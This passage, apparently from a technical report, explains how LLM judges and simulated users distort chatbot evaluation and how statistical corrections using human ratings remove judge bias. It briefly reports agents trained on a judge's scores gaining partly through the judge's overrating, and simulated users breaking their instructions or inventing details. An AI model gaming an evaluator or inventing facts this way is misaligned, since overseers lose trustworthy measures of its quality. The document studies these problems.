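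### Agents trained on the judge's scores

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by an overlapping team, provides the clearest evidence of a judge bias that changes with the chatbot. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to do better at these role-playing tasks. The model learned from conversations between two GPT-4 agents in one method and from its own conversations in another. Both methods kept mainly conversations that GPT-4, acting as judge, scored highly for reaching the goal. The researchers chose this score because GPT-4 had agreed best with people on it.

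Each agent then played 28 sessions on difficult tasks with GPT-3.5 as its partner. People and GPT-4 scored the same sessions from 0 to 10 on how well the agent reached its goal.

| Agent | People | GPT-4 as judge | Judge bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.89 | 3.25 | +0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.32 | 3.96 | +0.64 | 0.86 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 3.55 | 4.82 | +1.27 | 0.73 |
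| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 4.29 | 5.71 | +1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.08 | 4.21 | +0.13 | – |
| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 5.89 | +0.64 | 0.86 |

The full training raised the judge's score by 2.46 points and the human score by 1.40, so over 40% of the reported improvement was a change in the judge's bias. The judge's scores also put the best trained agent 0.18 points behind GPT-4, while human scores put it 0.96 behind.

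The judge agreed with people more closely on the agents' ranking than on their scores. It put 14 of the 15 pairs of agents in the same order as people did. The exception was the kind of comparison a developer might care about. The judge scored the agent trained on GPT-4's conversations 0.61 points above GPT-3.5, while people scored it 0.53 points below.

Wang and colleagues warn that the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's widens as training raises the scores GPT-4 gives an agent. Their figures suggest that the gap also depends on what the agent learned from. Starting from the untrained model, training on its own highly rated conversations widened the gap by 0.28 points, while training on GPT-4's widened it by 0.91. GPT-4 may overrate conversations that resemble its own, but that can't be the full explanation, because the gap for agents that ran on GPT-4 itself was only 0.64.

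With 28 sessions per agent, these numbers are rough. The paper doesn't test whether the bias grew by more than chance would explain. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the growth of 1.06 would have a standard error of about 0.65, so it could be chance. The overrating of the best trained agent is less likely to be chance, since under the same assumption its bias would be almost three standard errors from zero. The sample was also somewhat unusual. On 140 sessions per agent, which only GPT-4 scored, the reported improvement was 1.50 points, not 2.46.

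Many developers do something similar on a smaller scale when they try several versions of a chatbot and keep the one their judge scores highest. They are selecting partly for quality and partly for whatever the judge overrates. The more versions they try, the less they can infer about the chosen one from the judge's earlier agreement with people.

### Newer models' answers

Chatbots also change because their models improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on the answers of older, weaker models and tested them on those of newer, stronger ones. The older and newer models answered the same questions. The judges saw one right and one wrong answer to a question, in both orders, and had to pick the right one each time, so guessing would score 25%.

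The researchers trained three models as judges using three methods, one of which combined the other two. The table shows their accuracy on olympiad-style maths questions that they hadn't seen in training. The results for the trained judges are from the combined method.

| Judge | Untrained: older answers | Untrained: newer answers | Trained on older: older answers | Trained on older: newer answers | Trained on newer: newer answers |
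|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Their average drop was 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the untrained judges. The newer answers were already harder for these models to judge before training, so training on old answers doesn't seem to have made them more vulnerable to the change. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that judges need training on current models' answers.

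Training judges on newer answers raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the judge and the method. Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on newer answers than on older ones. The retrained judges were also about as accurate on older answers as judges trained on those, so updating a judge loses little accuracy in comparisons with previous models.

The drops were smaller, from 0.1 to 1.8 points, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields including law and psychology. In some subjects, a judge can evidently stay almost as accurate with a new generation of models.

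New questions often reduced accuracy more than new answers did. On the maths problems, the largest judge scored 2 to 10 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from its training. In conversations, both change at once, because a new chatbot's replies also change what users ask. The judge may then have to assess advice on subjects that never came up in the sessions people rated.

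The study used single answers with a known correct result, so it can't show how well judges match human opinions of a conversation. Both answers in each pair also came from the same model. A judge could lose very little accuracy on such pairs and still favour either the old or the new model when comparing the two. Measuring that bias requires human ratings of sessions from both chatbots.

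## When the user's side of the conversation is also simulated

To score a new chatbot, a judge needs conversations with it. Logged and scripted user messages may not fit the chatbot's replies, so many developers use a simulated user instead. The judge's score then depends on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one. In one comparison that involved no judge, an agent given the same tasks succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% of the time with simulated users.

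### Two errors in one score

Suppose the people who will use a new chatbot would rate their sessions 6.0 on average. The developer doesn't have those ratings yet, so a simulated tenant talks to the chatbot instead. She answers every question about the flat fully and politely, which makes the letters better, and people reading these sessions would rate them 6.8. The judge gives them 7.3. Its score is 1.3 points too high, for two reasons:

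7.3 − 6.0 = (7.3 − 6.8) + (6.8 − 6.0)

The first bracket is the judge bias, 0.5 points. The second is the simulator error, 0.8 points, which is the difference between the ratings people would give the simulated sessions and the real ones.

An agreement study compares a judge with people on the same transcripts, so it can measure judge bias but not simulator error. Even a judge that matched human readers perfectly would report 6.8. The two errors can also cancel. If the simulated user is harder to please than real users and the judge is lenient, the score may be about right by accident, and a more accurate judge would make the score worse.

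Simulator error may well affect two chatbots' scores differently, which would distort a comparison between them. For example, a simulated tenant who volunteers everything in her first message hides the advantage of a chatbot that asks good questions. An error that raised or lowered both scores equally wouldn't matter much to the comparison.

### Labels taken from finished conversations

As in the previous section, a session's probability is the product of the user's probabilities and the policy's. To simulate a new policy, a developer replaces the policy's probabilities and keeps the user's. This gives the right mix of sessions if the simulator writes each message as often as real users would after the same history.

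Developers often want to steer the simulator too, for example to test a chatbot on frustrated customers. Tennenholtz and colleagues, at Google Research and Tel Aviv University, examine a common way of doing this. A language model labels each finished conversation in the log, for example as "ends up frustrated", and the simulator learns to write the user's messages given that label. But the logged chatbot may have caused the frustration by being unhelpful. Given the same label, the simulated user will get angry even at a new chatbot that answers perfectly.

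Their simplest example is a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the bad one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged sessions ended in a purchase. The simulator learns from these sessions, each labeled "buys" or "leaves". In a test, half of the simulated customers get the label "buys", and they buy whatever the assistant recommends.

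| Assistant | True success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old, recommends each item half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New, always recommends the good item | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Always recommends the bad item | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from the same numbers. The simulator can't be used to distinguish the best possible assistant from the worst, and a flawless judge wouldn't help, because it would correctly count the same simulated purchases.

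Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove a result about variance. For a given label, take the probability of the user's messages under the true behaviour and divide it by their probability under the simulator. This ratio is a product over turns, and each turn's factor averages 1 over simulated sessions. If each factor has a variance of at least η, its mean square is at least 1 + η. Mean squares multiply across turns, so after *T* turns

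variance of the ratio ≥ (1 + η)^*T* − 1.

With η = 0.1, the variance bound is about 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20. If a developer corrected the simulation by weighting each session by this ratio, a variance of 1.6 would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 simulated sessions to about 385.

The theorem is about the ratio, although the paper describes this as an explosion in the variance of evaluation metrics. A judge's score from 1 to 10 can't have a variance above about 20, no matter how long the conversation is. The bound also requires every turn to contribute, and a policy change that doesn't affect the label contributes nothing. The shop example is the more serious warning for developers, because its error doesn't shrink with more sessions.

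### Three remedies and two sets of dialogues

Dropping the labels would remove the bias, but the developer could then no longer ask for a particular kind of user. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three other remedies:

- Use only facts that were settled before the conversation, such as the user's goal or a lack of patience. An impatient user may become frustrated or may not, depending on the chatbot.
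- Have the simulator generate the user's current state at each turn, such as mood or intention, from the conversation so far.
- Give the simulator a description of the chatbot it will face, such as its system prompt, so that it can learn how users respond to different chatbots.

The simulators were tested on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table compares real users with three trained simulators. The first had no steering, the second used a summary of the finished conversation as its label, and the third generated a state at each turn.

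| | Real users | No steering | Finished-conversation label | State at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.31 | 3.55 | 7.37 | 4.78 |
| Words per user message | 113 | 86 | 81 | 110 |
| Highly detailed requests | 11.5% | 11.3% | 24.5% | 21.1% |
| Gradual refinement of a request | 48.4% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Task left unresolved | 85.4% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 76.8% |

Generating a state at each turn resolved the distortion in length, but Tennenholtz and colleagues make the broader claim that it resolves the distortions in general. On detailed requests and gradual refinement, this simulator was only slightly closer to real users than the one with labels, and on unresolved tasks it was the furthest from them.

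The results on their other dataset, of people shopping for shoes, are much better. The simulators were trained on conversations with nine assistants and tested with four new ones that had different styles. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message and the simulator with labels wrote 25.4. A simulator that generated a state at each turn and was also given the assistant's system prompt wrote 11.8. It also expressed negative feelings 12.2% of the time, close to the 11.9% for real users, while the simulator with labels did so 26.8% of the time.

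In conversations of six turns or more, the user's total word count varied 7.2 times as much with the labelled simulator as with real users, but only 1.07 times as much with the combined remedies. These results show that a simulator can adapt its writing to an unfamiliar assistant, but not that a judge would rank the four assistants as real shoppers would.

### The same agent with real and simulated customers

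The best evidence on simulator error comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or books flights. A simulated customer normally makes the request, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers gave more information at once and were less likely to complain. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% were short,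 compared with 29%.

The people also filled in a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, and its score for how human the agent seemed was higher by 55%. A developer who used a typical simulator and this judge would therefore have two errors in the agent's favour. (On whether the task had succeeded, GPT-5.1 was slightly harsher than people.)

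The program's verdicts don't measure satisfaction either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. In some of these, people may have missed a mistake in the database, while in others the program may have rejected a good solution.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. Success on the 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people play the customer on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the differences at individual levels were larger. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where simulation had always failed,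 and 39.0% of the time on those where simulation had succeeded 60% of the time.

The gap on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks because simulation had failed in all five runs, and some would have succeeded in a sixth. That can't explain the 21-point gap at the 60% level, although that gap is based on only three tasks.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The success rate for speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%, with an average gap of 12 points from simulation. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was 39.4%, with an average gap of 20 points. Simulation could give a much less accurate estimate for a developer whose users differ from the simulated customers.

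Simulators can also make an agent look worse. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent tested on a newer version of τ-bench succeeded 61% of the time with people but only 22% with UserLM, a model trained to write like a user. The researchers attributed three quarters of the failures with UserLM to the simulator. Leaving out failures caused by the user or the test environment raised the success rates to 75% with people and 70% with UserLM.

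Successes can be misleading too. *ARGUS* (2026) found that with existing simulators, 48% to 61% of an agent's successes came in conversations where the simulated user had broken its instructions, compared with 34% with the paper's own method. Some simulated users revealed key information too early, and others gave in whenever the agent struggled. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that simulators using older models failed to keep to 10% to 40% of their goals. One simulated traveller who was supposed to have no credit card details made some up.

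Both studies with people used only one agent in their main experiments, so they show that simulation can misstate an agent's success rate, but they don't show how often it would rank two agents in the wrong order.

### A simulator tested against live experiments

*DIAL* (2025), from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, offers some evidence on comparisons. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues trained a user simulator on up to 160,000 of the chatbot's real sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. In each simulated session, they took the two user messages that most clearly marked it as simulated, sampled eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator toward the most convincing one. They repeated the process three times with a new discriminator each time.

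Chatbots' failure rates in simulated sessions correlated strongly with their failure rates in real ones. GPT-5 identified the failures in both, so any mistakes it made equally often in the two sets would largely cancel, which makes the comparison a fairly direct test of the simulator. But the correlation would still be high if every chatbot failed half as often in simulation as in reality.

A later study from the company, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), used this kind of simulator to choose a new policy. It replayed the openings of 1,500 real conversations and let the simulator and each candidate policy continue them. Another model then predicted whether the user would come back to the app. The researchers compared such predictions with results for 43 pairs of policies from 16 live experiments.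 Among pairs with a significant difference both in simulation and with real users, the same policy did better in both 86% of the time.

The 86% is encouraging, but a developer who has only the simulation can't apply it directly, because it leaves out every case in which simulation showed a significant difference and the live experiment didn't. Even if all 43 pairs had counted, the 95% interval would run from about 73% to 93%. Where the differences weren't significant, the directions matched no more often than chance. The researchers use the predictions only to rank policies, not to estimate the size of an improvement.

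They then tested their chosen policy on about 6,700 users, with a similar number on the old one. It raised the share who returned after a day by 2.15 percentage points and after a week by 2.60. Simulation had predicted the direction correctly, but it may have been wrong about how often users agree with the chatbot. They agreed less often in simulation under most of the policies trained this way, but more often in the live test. The live policy used a different base model, which could explain the difference. Returning to an app also doesn't necessarily mean that a user was satisfied with a conversation, particularly in mental health.

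### Whether a judge can spot the simulated user

One way to check a user simulator is to see whether a judge can tell its conversations from real ones. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) showed a judge one of each and asked which was real. Even with the best of ten prompts, the judge was right only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

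This result reflects the judge more than the realism of simulated users. The judge was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the test used conversations based on only 50 user goals. Specially trained discriminators do far better. Gul and colleagues trained one to recognise their final simulator, UserLM-2.0. On average, it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9% probability of being real. Real conversations averaged 96% across this discriminator and similar ones trained on the other simulators.

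Using the judge to train a simulator also worked badly. The simulator fooled at least one of three detectors in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 71.8% when the researchers replaced the judge with a discriminator they retrained every 25 steps.

A simulated user must sound real and also convey the user's goals. A conversation counted as valid if it passed as real with at least one detector, conveyed at least 80% of the user's goals, ended properly and had no gross errors such as repeated messages. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 80.2% of real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, the rate was only 6.7%, mainly because it rarely sounded like a person. On tasks with seven separate goals, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%, while the rate for real conversations was 82%.

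A detector's success doesn't reveal the size of the simulator error. It may recognise a simulator by its punctuation, which would hardly affect how well the chatbot does. The opposite problem is more worrying. The discriminators trained by Gul and colleagues read only the user's messages, because the assistant's replies would have given the answer away. They therefore can't check whether a message makes sense as a response to what the chatbot just said, which is the main reason for having a simulated user at all. (The discriminator in *DIAL* read the whole conversation.)

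### EYT-Bench and its human check

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EYT-Bench, which separates the simulated user, the tested model and the judge. The simulated user has a personal profile, a mood and a goal. Each conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the judge scores each reply for empathy, fit with the user's profile and how human it sounds.

The design requires the three roles to go to different model families, so that no model favours others from its own family. In the main experiments, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the simulated user, the judge and one of the 17 tested models. If Gemini represents satisfied users in an unusual way, this may affect both how it simulates the user and what it rewards as the judge.

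At each turn, the tested model has to guess the simulated user's intention and emotion, and the simulator also provides the answers used to grade those guesses. If the simulator writes a message badly, a model could lose points for understanding it as most people would.

For the human check, five annotators scored 59 turns from ten of the simulated conversations. The table compares the judge's scores with the average human score.

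| | Correlation | Judge bias, on a scale of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.87 | +7.8 |
| Fit with the user's profile | 0.74 | +9.0 |
| Sounding human | 0.58 | +5.4 |

The annotators could see the judge's scores, which probably raised agreement. They rated only replies to simulated users, so their scores provide evidence about bias in the judge but not about errors in the simulator.

The judge's leniency on empathy grew from 3.6 points early in a conversation to 10 points later. It was greatest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 16 points, though that estimate is very rough because there were so few turns per model. Leniency that large matters because most of the 17 models' empathy scores were within 10 points of one another.

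Gong and colleagues also replaced Gemini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge on 46 conversations. They describe the result as a general shift in scores that left the ranking of models intact. But the changes in empathy scores ranged from a 61-point fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a 31-point rise for Gemini 3 Flash. Changes that uneven seem hard to reconcile with an intact ranking, although each is based on only about four conversations.

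## Using human ratings of new sessions to correct a judge

A developer who suspects that a judge overrates a new chatbot can measure the bias by having people rate some of the chatbot's sessions. Subtracting that bias from the judge's average gives an estimate that is right on average, however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects only how many human ratings the developer needs, and in published tests, using a judge has usually reduced that number by less than half.

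### The correction step by step

1. Collect many sessions with the new chatbot and have the judge score all of them.
2. Pick a random subset and have people rate it without seeing the judge's scores.
3. On that subset, average the human score minus the judge score, and add the result to the judge's overall average.

With *N* judged sessions, *n* rated ones, *J* for the judge's score and *H* for the human score,

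estimate = average of *J* over *N* sessions + average of (*H* − *J*) over *n* sessions.

The first average tends towards the judge's true mean for this chatbot, and the second tends towards the human mean minus the judge's mean. Adding them cancels the judge's mean and leaves the human mean, even if the judge ignores the conversation and scores at random.

The cancellation requires a judge that stays fixed. If the developer rewrites the judge's prompt until its scores match the human ratings, the judge will agree with human raters more on the rated sessions than it would on the rest, and the correction will probably be too small.

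When *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance of the estimate is very nearly

Var(*J*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *J*)/*n*.

Judge scores are cheap, so the developer can collect enough of them to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on how much the gap between human and judge scores varies from session to session. If a judge always scored exactly two points too high, a single human rating would be enough to correct it. The developer needs more human ratings when the gap is less predictable.

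Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its confidence intervals require no assumptions about how the predictions were made. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that these intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while those of an earlier correction method did so only under very strong assumptions.

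### The flattering chatbot with 200 ratings

For good-or-bad verdicts, the squared difference between human and judge is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so

Var(*H* − *J*) = (1 − agreement rate) − bias².

The table applies this to the invented chatbot whose new version flatters its users, with 200 rated sessions and very many judged ones.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
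| Agreement rate | 85% | 60% |
| Judge bias | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Variance of human minus judge | 0.146 | 0.270 |
| Variance of human ratings | 0.224 | 0.248 |
| Standard error, corrected judge | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Standard error, human ratings alone | 0.033 | 0.035 |

For the old chatbot, the developer would need about 307 ratings to get the same precision without the judge. For the new one, 200 ratings and a judge give only as much precision as 184 ratings alone, so the judge doesn't reduce the number of ratings the developer needs.

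The correction still prevents a bad release. The judge's raw scores showed a ten-point improvement, while the corrected estimates would on average show a fall from 0.66 to 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.046 on the difference. But the developer could have learned as much by averaging the human ratings alone.

Most new versions differ from the old one by much less than 20 points. Suppose the true improvement is two points and the judge is as good on both versions as it was on the old chatbot. For an even chance of a statistically significant result, the developer would need about 2,800 ratings per version with the judge and 4,300 without it. The reduction is worthwhile, but 2,800 ratings is still far more than most agreement studies have collected.

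### The limit on savings

Weighting the correction keeps a poor judge from reducing precision. The weighted estimator starts from the human average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average over all sessions and its average over the rated ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the estimator above, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. When there are many judged sessions, the best λ is the covariance of *H* and *J* divided by the variance of *J*.

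For the flattering chatbot, the best λ is 0.43, which brings the standard error down to 0.033 and makes 200 ratings worth about 224. For the old chatbot λ is 0.69, and 200 ratings are worth about 352. (In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the ratings, which costs a little precision.)

The best weighting multiplies the effective number of ratings by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better without modelling the prompts, if verdicts are either good or bad and ratings are chosen at random. They also proved that this factor is at most two when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the share of answers that people approve.

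That condition is easy to meet with a chatbot people like. If they approve of 90% of its sessions and the judge agrees with them on 85%, the factor can't exceed two, and the formula gives a limit of 1.5 at those rates. The judge would then save at most a third of the human ratings.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human ratings a developer needs. A judge that calls a random 90% of those sessions good would agree with people 82% of the time and have no bias, but its verdicts would carry no information about which sessions people liked. Because the developer can't know in advance that the bias is zero, they would need as many ratings as they would without the judge.

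Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for GPT-4 on the MT-Bench votes. It was below two for all six models, though close to two for some. They also report that in earlier work, such corrections rarely increased the effective number of ratings by more than 50%.

Developers can reduce the standard error somewhat by splitting sessions into groups and correcting the judge's scores separately in each group. If the developer of the flattering chatbot can recognise flattering sessions, and has people rate 120 of those and 80 plain ones, the standard error falls from 0.037 to 0.030. Human ratings alone, grouped in the same way, would give 0.032. The judge helps a little here because its overrating is more predictable within each group than across all sessions.

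### Borrowing the correction from the old chatbot

Rating every new version is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and reuse them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that seems suited to this. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it calls good, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it calls bad:

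estimate = (judge's average + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If those two rates stay the same, the estimate remains right even when the new chatbot has many more or fewer good sessions than the old one. A difference correction borrowed from the old chatbot can be wrong in that case. Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of constant rates by pointing out that developers commonly use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers.

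In the flattering example the judge and prompt are also the same, yet specificity falls from 69% to 30%, because most of the new chatbot's bad sessions are flattering ones that the judge likes. With the old rates (a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%), the formula gives

(0.82 + 0.69 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.69 − 1) ≈ 0.82.

The "corrected" estimate is the same as the raw one, and slightly worse than simply subtracting the old bias.

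*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives estimates of that lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
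| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted correction, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong estimate much worse, with an interval far from zero. Only the weighted correction got the direction right, and it overstated the lead. Fiedler takes the overstatement as a sign that even the best method works poorly with a judge this bad. A chance difference between the calibration and test questions could also explain it, since the method's validity doesn't depend on the judge's quality.

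On maths the two models were nearly tied, and the judge's accuracy didn't differ significantly between them. Using the same error rates for both models still gave Qwen a significant lead, of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with another. When models are close, finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore weak grounds for using the same rates for both.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report whether they corrected the judge's scores, whether people labeled sessions from one model or from every model, the number of labels, the judge's error rates on each model with intervals, and which sources of chance variation the main interval covers. With a small sample, the usual formula can understate the uncertainty. If a judge disagrees with people on 10% of sessions, 20 ratings will contain no disagreement about one time in eight, and the formula would then put the ratings' contribution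 to the standard error at zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests small-sample corrections in simulations that vary the judge's bias and the number of labels, and on five real sets of human labels.

Even with the right error rates, this kind of correction can be less precise than human ratings alone. The formula in Lee and colleagues implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to save any human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

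### Testing an old correction on each new chatbot

A compromise is to learn the correction on the old chatbot and use a few ratings to check it on each new one. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected value of a more trusted rating. The curve can also account for reply length, because judges often favour long replies. They then recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted ratings for each new chatbot and testing whether the remaining errors average zero.

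They tried this on 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The four others were a copy of it, a version with different standing instructions, a larger Llama model, and a version told to be unhelpful. The first three passed, but the unhelpful one failed because the corrected judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In this experiment, GPT-5 rather than people supplied the trusted ratings, and GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The results therefore show that a cheap model's scores can predict those of a more expensive one. The experiment also used only first-turn messages and a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, which is easier to detect than one that has become slightly too agreeable.

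Passing such a test gives only limited reassurance. With 100 good-or-bad ratings and the disagreement seen on the old invented chatbot, the average error has a standard error of about 0.04. The test would miss a five-point change in the judge's bias about three times in four, and a change that size is more than enough to reverse a comparison between similar versions. It seems better to add the measured error to the estimate whether or not the error is significant. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but advise against reporting a policy's score by default after a failed test, partly because the adjustment fixes only the mean. But that is enough for a developer who wants to know average approval.

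They report ordering pairs of policies with 99% accuracy at one fourteenth of the cost of rating everything, which also looks like a much larger saving than the factor-of-two limit from Dorner and colleagues. That figure compares about 250 trusted ratings, all of the old policy, with about 25,000 ratings of all five policies, and it leaves out the cost of checking each new policy. Most of the 25,000 ratings were unnecessary for ordering policies this different. Across all their settings, the uncorrected judge ordered about 91% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the recommended correction.

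For single replies, reweighting the old policy's logged replies did much worse than having the new policy write fresh ones. Reweighting ordered 38% of pairs correctly, and 47% with stabilised weights, when guessing would give 50%. The old policy seldom wrote the kinds of replies that the new policies typically did, and the software's estimates of each reply's probability were unreliable.

### Interviews conducted by AI

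Most of these tests used single answers, but *MELISSA* (2025) tested corrections on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI and annotated by experts. Its method splits each conversation into parts and learns from the experts' judgements how to adjust the judge's scores. The adjustment alone cut the error by more than half.

The paper concludes that the judges mainly struggled to use the scale as experts do, and were better at telling good interviews from bad. If so, ratings of conversations may be well suited to correction, since consistent leniency is easy to remove. GPT-4o mini with the adjustment also beat Claude 3.5 without it, though a fairer comparison would have adjusted both. Having the judge audit its own evaluations gave mixed results and often introduced unnecessary changes.

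### Whose sessions and whose ratings

All these corrections estimate the average rating that the chosen raters would give to the kind of session they were shown. If people rate sessions with a simulated user, the correction removes the judge's bias but leaves the simulator error.

The developer can get real sessions with the new chatbot by releasing it to a small random share of users. A few hundred ratings of these sessions are better evidence than thousands of ratings of simulated sessions. People reading the transcripts can provide the ratings, but the corrected estimate will then predict readers' opinions, which may differ from users' opinions.

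Asking users for ratings creates a different problem, because those who answer aren't a random sample. Suppose 46% of users like the flattering chatbot, but only 10% of them leave a rating, compared with 20% of dissatisfied users. Only about 30% of the ratings will be positive. Adding the judge's scores and applying the usual correction raises the estimate to 34%, still 12 points too low. More ratings collected this way wouldn't help. It would be better for the developer to choose users at random and follow up with those who don't reply.
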